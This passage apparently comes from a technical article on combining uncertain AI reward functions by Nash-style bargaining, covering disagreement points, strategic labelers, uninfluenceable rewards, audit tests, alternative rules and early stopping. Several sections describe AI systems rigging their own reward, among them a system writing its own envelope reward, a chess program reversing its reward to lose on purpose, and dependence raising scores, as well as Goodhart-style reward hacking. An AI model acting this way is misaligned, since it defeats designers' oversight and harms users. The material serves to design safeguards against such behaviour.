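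Near-duplicates are harder, since someone has to decide which candidates are similar enough to share credence. A designer could first divide credence among broad interpretations, such as smiles and wellbeing, and then divide each share among the versions of that interpretation. But each version still has its own veto, so a slightly altered copy that scores Idle highly could block a policy that the original would allow.

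Duplicates can also distort the scores themselves. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that adding near-identical answers to the data can significantly change the reward function that standard RLHF learns. Their remedy weights each answer based on how similar it is to the others. A similar weighting could help a designer assign credence to reward functions when some are duplicates, though the paper studies duplicated answers rather than duplicated reward functions.

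### Exaggerated scores

Human feedback can also be dishonest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that data labelers become strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. They would gain nothing by multiplying all of a candidate's scores by ten, since the option that maximizes the Nash product doesn't depend on units.

Exaggerating only the disagreement value does work. Suppose R1's supporters report that Idle produces 100 smiles instead of none. If the disagreement point is inaction, d becomes (100, 0) and the chance of Extreme rises from 4 to 9.1 per cent. But if they report 101, no policy satisfies both candidates, so the tactic can leave them with nothing.

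They could also hide a candidate's diminishing returns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calculates that if two equally probable candidates with square-root scores divide a budget, hiding one candidate's diminishing returns raises its share from a half to two thirds under the Nash solution, but only to 61.8 per cent under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if labelers can't benefit from misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labelers report. A method is approximately strategyproof if any such benefit is small. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes an approximately strategyproof method called the Median-of-MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of preferences that best explains a labeler's answers,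 and taking a median limits the effect of any one labeler's answers.

A designer could use medians for disagreement values as well. If four reviewers estimate that Idle produces no smiles and a fifth claims 100, the average is 20 but the median is still 0. The median protects against one dishonest reviewer but not a dishonest majority. It also excludes the fifth reviewer's estimate even if they alone have noticed something real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same trade-off between encouraging honest reports and getting the best final policy for training in general.

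### Added and missing policies

Adding a terrible policy can make Extreme certain to be chosen under the worst-case point, though not under the status-quo or inaction points. Leaving out a good policy can affect the result under any disagreement point. For example, with d = (0, 0), the compromise policy Shared, which scores (700, 9), is certain to be chosen. If the process that generates policies omits Shared, the chance of Extreme rises from zero to 4 per cent.

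Omitted policies are harder to detect than added ones, since reviewers can check only the policies they are shown. It would help to have a separate team or a different system also search for compromises, because it could find ones the first search left out.

### Fixing the point in advance

The simplest safeguard is to calculate d before deployment and store the numbers where the system can't change them. Storing only a rule, such as "whatever Idle scores this month", is not enough because the system can still influence the score.

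Fixed disagreement values become outdated as conditions change. If conditions worsen, as when the delivery robot's usual roads flooded, there may be no policy that meets the old values. The designer needs to plan for this in advance, such as by having the system switch to a safe fallback while people investigate. If conditions improve, the old values may be too low and allow policies that are worse than what people would now have without the system.

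Fixing d also doesn't prevent users from becoming dependent on the system for other reasons. Dependence might raise the R1 score because dependent users smile at their screens more often. People would then struggle if they switched the system off, even though d had stayed at (0, 0). At least one candidate reward function should therefore measure how well people cope without the system.

### Using a default the system can't affect

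A more flexible safeguard is to define d by what would have happened if nobody had switched the system on. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with a reward written in an envelope. A system told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own reward. If it is told to maximise the reward that would have been there had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by changing what is in the envelope.

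"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the system can discover but not change. By the same standard, the disagreement point d could change when someone learns more about life without the system, but not because of anything the system did. In the dependence example, d would stay at (0, 0) even after switching the system off meant losing 50 points.

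Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world based on the career example. In one case both parents would recommend becoming a doctor. The ordinary system avoided asking either parent, because while the reward remained uncertain, it could count half the value of the banker's money. Its expected score was 4.9, but it scored -0.1 under the correct reward. A system that used the answer the mother would have given went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

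They also show that it isn't enough for the system to have no effect on average. In one example, a chess program is rewarded for winning, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that its reward favours white is still one half, but the program does better by reversing the reward because losing on purpose is easier. Auditors who checked only the average disagreement value could miss a similar swap.

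The main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the system. The system can bias this estimate if it produces it, so someone else should. One option is to withhold the system from a randomly chosen group of people and estimate d from their results. These people miss out on the system's benefits, and the estimate is wrong if the system affects them indirectly, for example through friends who use it. Armstrong and colleagues add that people must settle a great deal in advance to make a process uninfluenceable, because a process they can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable.

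### Restricting policies and recording changes

The designer can also exclude policies that make life without the system much worse. Before approving a policy, reviewers would estimate what would happen if the system stopped after following it for a month or a year. They could check the estimate by switching the system off for short periods. Almost any useful service creates some dependence, so a strict limit on dependence would exclude good policies. To set a looser limit, the designer has to decide how much dependence to accept for a given benefit.

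The designer should record every change to the candidates, credences, scores, policies and disagreement point, along with who made it and why. After each change, an independent reviewer can run the bargain with the old and new inputs and compare the results. A jump in the chance of Extreme from 4 to 27 per cent would be obvious.

A gradual change is easier to miss. If R2's disagreement value fell by one point a month, the chance of Extreme would rise by only 0.45 percentage points each month but would reach 27 per cent after 50 months. Reviewers should therefore compare each month's result with the original as well as with the previous month's.

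## Testing the choice and comparing rules that need no disagreement point

Comparing each month's result with the original catches problems after deployment. A reviewer can look for them beforehand by changing one input at a time and checking whether the chosen policy responds as it should.

### Six tests and their pass conditions

The reviewer should set the limits in this table before seeing any results.

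| Test | What the reviewer does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Vary d | Moves each disagreement value across its plausible range | The chance of each harmful policy stays below its limit |
| Dominated policies | Adds policies that are terrible for some candidate, then removes the dominated ones already listed | The chosen policy stays the same |
| Severity | Makes the worst policy ten times worse, then a hundred times worse | The expected loss from that policy doesn't grow |
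| Unlikely objector | Adds a candidate with a trivial complaint and, separately, one that alone detects a disaster | The complaint doesn't stop the system, and the warning makes the disaster less likely |
| Constant shift | Adds 200 to all of one candidate's scores and reruns the whole calculation | The chosen policy stays the same |
| Rare disasters | Lists every outcome the chosen policy could produce, with its probability | The chance of a disaster over all planned runs stays below its limit |

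Suppose d is Idle's scores, (0, 0), but the true values could lie anywhere from -10 to 10 for R1 and from -2 to 2 for R2. The chance of Extreme then ranges from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, the bargain fails the test even though the central estimate, 4.0 per cent, is within the limit. With two candidates and a straight frontier, the reviewer needs to check only the four corners of the range. With more candidates, it is safer to sample points inside the range too.

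Moving d part of the way towards the chosen policy's scores shouldn't change the choice, because every gain shrinks by the same fraction. De Clippel used this condition, and it is also the main one in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (1991). In the worked example, moving d from (0, 0) halfway to the solution, to (25, 2.8), leaves the chance of Extreme at 4.0 per cent, so a program that gives a different answer contains an error.

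The severity test separates disagreement points that stay fixed as the disaster gets worse from those that fall with it. When d is Current's scores, the chance of choosing Extreme reaches zero once Extreme's R2 score falls to -237.5. The worst-case and random-dictator points fail the test because, with either one, the chance of choosing Extreme hardly depends on that score.

The objector test is the hardest to pass. With Idle as the disagreement point, a complaint about energy use stops the system. With the full worst-case point, the system keeps working, but the chance of Extreme remains at 49.5 per cent when the only candidate that measures the poisoning of a river has a credence of one in a million. The reviewer has to look at what each candidate measures as well as its credence.

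The constant-shift test checks both the rule and the software. If a program adds 200 to R2's scores but keeps a stored disagreement value of 0, the chance of Extreme rises from 4 to 95 per cent.

The chance of a rare disaster grows with the number of runs. If 20 deployments each draw separately from the 4 per cent lottery, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one follows Extreme. The reviewer should also check the range of outcomes within policies that aren't labelled as lotteries. A policy that scores 20 with 99 per cent probability and -980 otherwise has the same average as a certain 10, so the Nash product gives both the same score.

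### Bargaining when the disagreement point is uncertain

Varying d may show that the result depends on a value nobody knows precisely. The designer could then average the plausible disagreement points and bargain once from the average, or bargain from each point separately and average the resulting lotteries.

Suppose R2's score for Idle is equally likely to be 0 or -50. Bargaining separately from each score gives Extreme a probability of 4.0 per cent in one case and 26.8 per cent in the other, an average of 15.4 per cent. Bargaining once from the average score of -25 also gives 15.4 per cent, because the frontier is straight and neither separate bargain reaches an end of it. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of "linear solutions", which includes the Nash and egalitarian solutions, from conditions on uncertain disagreement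 points.

If the frontier bends, bargaining once from the average disagreement point can be better for every candidate than bargaining separately from each possible point. The earlier options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). With equal credences, and d equally likely to be (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6), the separate bargains give (0.80, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.80), an average of 0.63 for each candidate. A single bargain from the average point, (0.3, 0.3), selects the middle option, which gives each candidate 0.7.

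*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes disagreement point concavity, the condition that parties never prefer waiting for the uncertainty to end over bargaining immediately from their expected disagreement payoffs. The Nash solution doesn't always meet this condition. For example, suppose R2's score for Idle is equally likely to be 0 or -300. If the designer waits to learn the score before bargaining, Extreme gets an average chance of 52 per cent and R2's expected score is -47. If the designer bargains immediately from the expected score of -150, Extreme's chance rises to 72 per cent and R2's expected score falls to -69.

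A more cautious approach is to judge each candidate's result by its smallest gain across the plausible disagreement points. Bossert and Peters prove that, for bargaining sets with a strictly sloping frontier, a rule is efficient by this standard only if it follows a fixed path. From any disagreement point d, such a rule moves the candidates' gains along the same path until they reach the frontier, never lowering any candidate's gain.

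The Nash solution fails this standard in the example with the bent frontier. Each candidate's smallest gain is 0.2, but choosing (0.85, 0.35) from one disagreement point and (0.35, 0.85) from the other would raise both to 0.25. The egalitarian solution meets the standard because it always gives equal gains, but a fixed path through smiles and wellbeing requires an exchange rate between them.

If the true value will become known before the system has to act, the designer should usually wait and bargain then. Otherwise, averaging the possible values can undermine a veto. In the example with values of 0 and -50, the 15.4 per cent lottery gives R2 an expected score of -6.9, which is worse than Idle if Idle's true score is 0. Applying step 5 with each candidate's highest plausible disagreement value prevents this. But wide ranges may leave no eligible policy, and the designer then needs better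 measurements or a safe fallback.

### Random errors that favour one side

Even errors that are equally likely in every direction can bias the result. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, imagine a divorcing couple who can ask a court to decide at random who owns a vase before they bargain over everything else. Each request moves the disagreement point d a tiny distance in a random direction.

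In their example, the first party can score up to 1, and the second can score up to 1 minus half of the first party's score. With d at (0.2, 0.1), the Nash solution is (1, 0.5). The first party already has its maximum score, so moving d in its favour changes nothing, while moving d against it lowers its score. If the court moves d by a small distance ε, the first party loses about 0.35ε on average and the second gains about 0.17ε. The second party therefore has a reason to keep going to court. The bias is much smaller under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but the first party still loses 0.115ε² on average.

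Kapeller and Steinerberger prove that only one rule is both unaffected on average by such moves and independent of the parties' units. It gives the average of the points where d would first hit the frontier if it moved at random. That average can fall short of the frontier, so they treat it as a minimum that any reasonable solution should give both parties. With d at (0, 0) in the same example, the minimum is about (0.60, 0.63). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (0.67, 0.67), which meets it, but the Nash solution gives (1, 0.5), which is below the minimum for the second party. They found no case in which the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fell below the minimum, but they have not proved that it never does.

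Opposite errors in measuring d cancel out in the middle of a straight frontier, but may not near an end. For example, with Current as the disagreement point, the chance of Extreme is 0.25 per cent. If the measured R2 value is equally likely to be 0.9 points too high or too low, the chance is either zero or 0.66 per cent, which averages 0.33 per cent. A reviewer should therefore rerun the bargain with many simulated errors and compare the average with the original result.

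### Choosing the policy and the reference together

A rule with no reference point would avoid these difficulties. However, *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome* (Vartiainen, 2007) cites a proof by Conley, McLean and Wilkie that no such rule can satisfy all the standard axioms of bargaining theory.

Vartiainen proposes a rule that determines the reference point along with the solution. In the motivating example, two roommates negotiate household rules in the only available flat in town. They have to go on living together even if they disagree, and nobody knows how that would turn out. Among all pairs of available outcomes in which one is at least as good as the other for both parties, the rule selects the pair with the largest product of gains. The better outcome is the solution and the worse one is the reference point. For two parties, this is the only rule that meets suitably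 extended versions of Nash's four conditions.

In the worked example with equal credences, Vartiainen's rule selects Idle as the reference and the lottery with a 4 per cent chance of Extreme as the solution. But the product grows as the reference gets worse, so if the designer adds a dominated policy that scores (0, -1000), that policy becomes the reference and the rule selects Extreme with probability 1. The rule removes the designer's choice of d but makes the result depend on the list of policies.

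### The zero hidden in a minimum

The minimum rule appears to need no reference, and in the worked example it selects Modest for certain, even with lotteries allowed.

Now add 200 to every R2 score. R2 still ranks all policies and lotteries as before, but Modest scores (10, 210) and Extreme scores (1000, 100). R1's score is now the lower one at Modest, so the rule adds Extreme to the lottery until the two expected scores are equal:

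$$10+990q=210-110q$$

This gives q = 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The minimum rule is the egalitarian solution with each candidate's zero as its disagreement value, so the designers of the Lavaland robot had to choose a reference. If software puts those zeros in the wrong place, the rule can select a disaster it would otherwise avoid.

A soft minimum, which is a smooth version of the minimum, has the same problem. The cautious formula given earlier for combining reward models is an example, and the smaller its β, the closer it comes to the minimum. For a constant c added to R2's scores, the best lottery with equal credences has

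$$q=\frac{c+\beta\ln 9}{1100}$$

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With β = 10, adding 200 points raises the chance of Extreme from 2.0 to 20.2 per cent. Smoothing the minimum doesn't reduce the effect of the shift, which still adds 18 percentage points.

### Rules based on best and worst scores

Three other rules use the candidates' best or worst scores.

- **Kalai-Smorodinsky.** As described earlier, this solution equalises the candidates' fractional gains. It relies on both d and each candidate's best score.
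- **Minimax regret.** A candidate's regret is the difference between its best score and the score it receives, and this rule makes the largest regret as small as possible. Its reference is each candidate's best score.
- **Range scaling.** This rule rescales each candidate's scores to run from 0 to 1, then chooses the policy with the highest credence-weighted sum. It relies on each candidate's best and worst scores.

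With Idle as the disagreement point, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Extreme a chance of 8.3 per cent if the designer counts all policies, which makes R1's best score 1,000. If the designer counts only policies that pass step 5, R1's best score is 100 and the chance is 4.3 per cent. Kapeller and Steinerberger define the solution using the best scores over all policies, but their example uses only outcomes that are at least as good as d for both parties. A designer has to specify which version the software uses.

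Minimax regret on the raw scores gives Extreme a 90 per cent chance, because the possible loss is 990 points under R1 and only 110 under R2. If the designer first divides each candidate's scores by their range, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. Range scaling narrowly selects Modest, by 1.01 to 1.00, as in the earlier rescaling example.

The next table shows how these rules do on three of the tests when credences are equal and lotteries are allowed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rows use Idle as the disagreement point, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky row also uses the best scores over all policies. Each number is the chance of Extreme.

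| Rule | Original scores | 200 added to R2 | Policy scoring (0, -1000) added | Extreme scores -10,000 under R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| Minimum | 0% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax regret, raw | 90% | 90% | 90% | 9% |
| Minimax regret, scaled | 49.7% | 49.7% | 90.1% | 49.7% |
| Range scaling | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

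A worse disaster does not affect scaled minimax regret because it also stretches R2's range. This rule is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measured from the full worst-case point, because making every candidate lose the same fraction of its range also makes every candidate gain the same fraction above its lowest score. Severity does not affect range scaling either, though the table doesn't show it. Modest leads by the same narrow margin whether Extreme scores -100 or -10,000.

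In their standard forms, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and minimax regret rules ignore credences, so they would give the same results if R1 had a credence of 1 per cent. Minimax regret can also depend on d. Bossert and Peters describe a bargaining version that takes each party's best score only from outcomes at least as good as d for everyone.

Peitler recommends a form of range scaling that keeps the disagreement point, d. Each party's score is 0 at d and 1 at its best outcome that leaves nobody worse off than at d, and the rule maximises the sum of these scores. Unlike the Nash solution, it passes Peitler's test for lotteries.

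With Idle as d, R1's best eligible score is 100 and R2's is 10, so Modest scores 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. The lottery with a 1 in 11 chance of Extreme scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the rule chooses Modest. If the designer weights the sum by credence, the choice jumps from Modest to that lottery when the credence in R1 exceeds about 53 per cent. This jump is a disadvantage compared with the Nash solution, which changes gradually, but R2's veto still limits the damage.

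### Stopping optimisation early

Another way to limit Goodhart effects is to optimise an imperfect reward less. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising too far does harm. They scaled the true reward so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1, then trained policies on an imperfect reward with increasing optimisation pressure. Their measure, the normalised drop height, is how far the true reward ends below its peak.

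The environments were small and included grids, trees and randomly generated problems. Each imperfect reward blended the true reward with another random one. A drop occurred in 19.3 per cent of the experiments.

They explain the drop geometrically. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides, and training first moves in the direction the imperfect reward favours. When training reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side. The new direction may lower the true reward even though the original direction raised it.

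Their early-stopping method assumes that the designer can limit the difference between the two rewards to an angle θ. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies the same way. Training stops when the improvement in the imperfect reward, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times that reward's overall strength. Training further would lower at least one reward within θ of the imperfect one.

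Early stopping therefore resembles a status-quo point that moves with every training step and gives every reward within θ a veto. Like other vetoes, it may stop training to protect one possible reward even when most of the others would still improve. The method prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the method may give no protection.

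Karwowski and colleagues also derived a training objective that maximises the lowest score over all rewards of equal strength within an angle θ of the imperfect reward. It favours behaviour changes in the imperfect reward's direction and penalises changes in other directions. They tested only early stopping, not this objective. Because the objective compares scores across rewards to find the lowest, it depends on where each reward has its zero, so adding different constants to the possible rewards could change the policy.

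A reviewer can use their measure to test a bargain by treating one candidate as the true reward. If R2 is the true reward in the worked example, its scaled score is 1 for Modest and 0 for Extreme. Moving from Modest to the bargain then lowers the score by the probability of Extreme, which is 0.04 with Idle as the disagreement point and 0.495 with the full worst-case point.

### Is bargaining better than scaled expected value?

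In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively rank bargaining below at least one rule that maximises expected value after scaling all moral theories to the same spread, measured by, for example, range or standard deviation. Their deciding reasons were two objections described earlier, that bargaining tolerates gambles on extreme outcomes and that its results depend on how decisions are grouped.

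Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider fanaticism the most plausible ground for resisting their conclusion. In their example, Heiyau is almost sure that insects can't suffer, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Multiplying that number by even a tiny credence leads her to spend nearly all her time and money on insects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure whether bargaining's greater resistance to such reasoning is a virtue. They cite Nick Beckstead's argument that any theory that avoids fanaticism is objectionably timid, since it sometimes rules out trading a tiny reduction in the chance of success for an arbitrarily large increase in the prize.

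The case for bargaining is stronger for reward functions, because an AI system can bargain over whole policies, which reduces the grouping problem, and a designer can exclude lotteries that might select a disaster. Scaled expected value also does badly in the worked example. If the designer measures spread along the frontier, R1's difference of 990 points and R2's difference of 110 count equally, so the rule selects the policy that scores highest under whichever candidate has the higher credence. At 51 per cent credence in R1, it selects Extreme for certain.

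With Idle as the disagreement point, R2's veto keeps the chance of Extreme below 9.1 per cent even if the designer has put far too much credence in R1. This protection comes more from the choice of disagreement point than from the Nash product. If the full worst-case point is used instead, with 51 per cent credence in R1, the chance of Extreme is 50.5 per cent.
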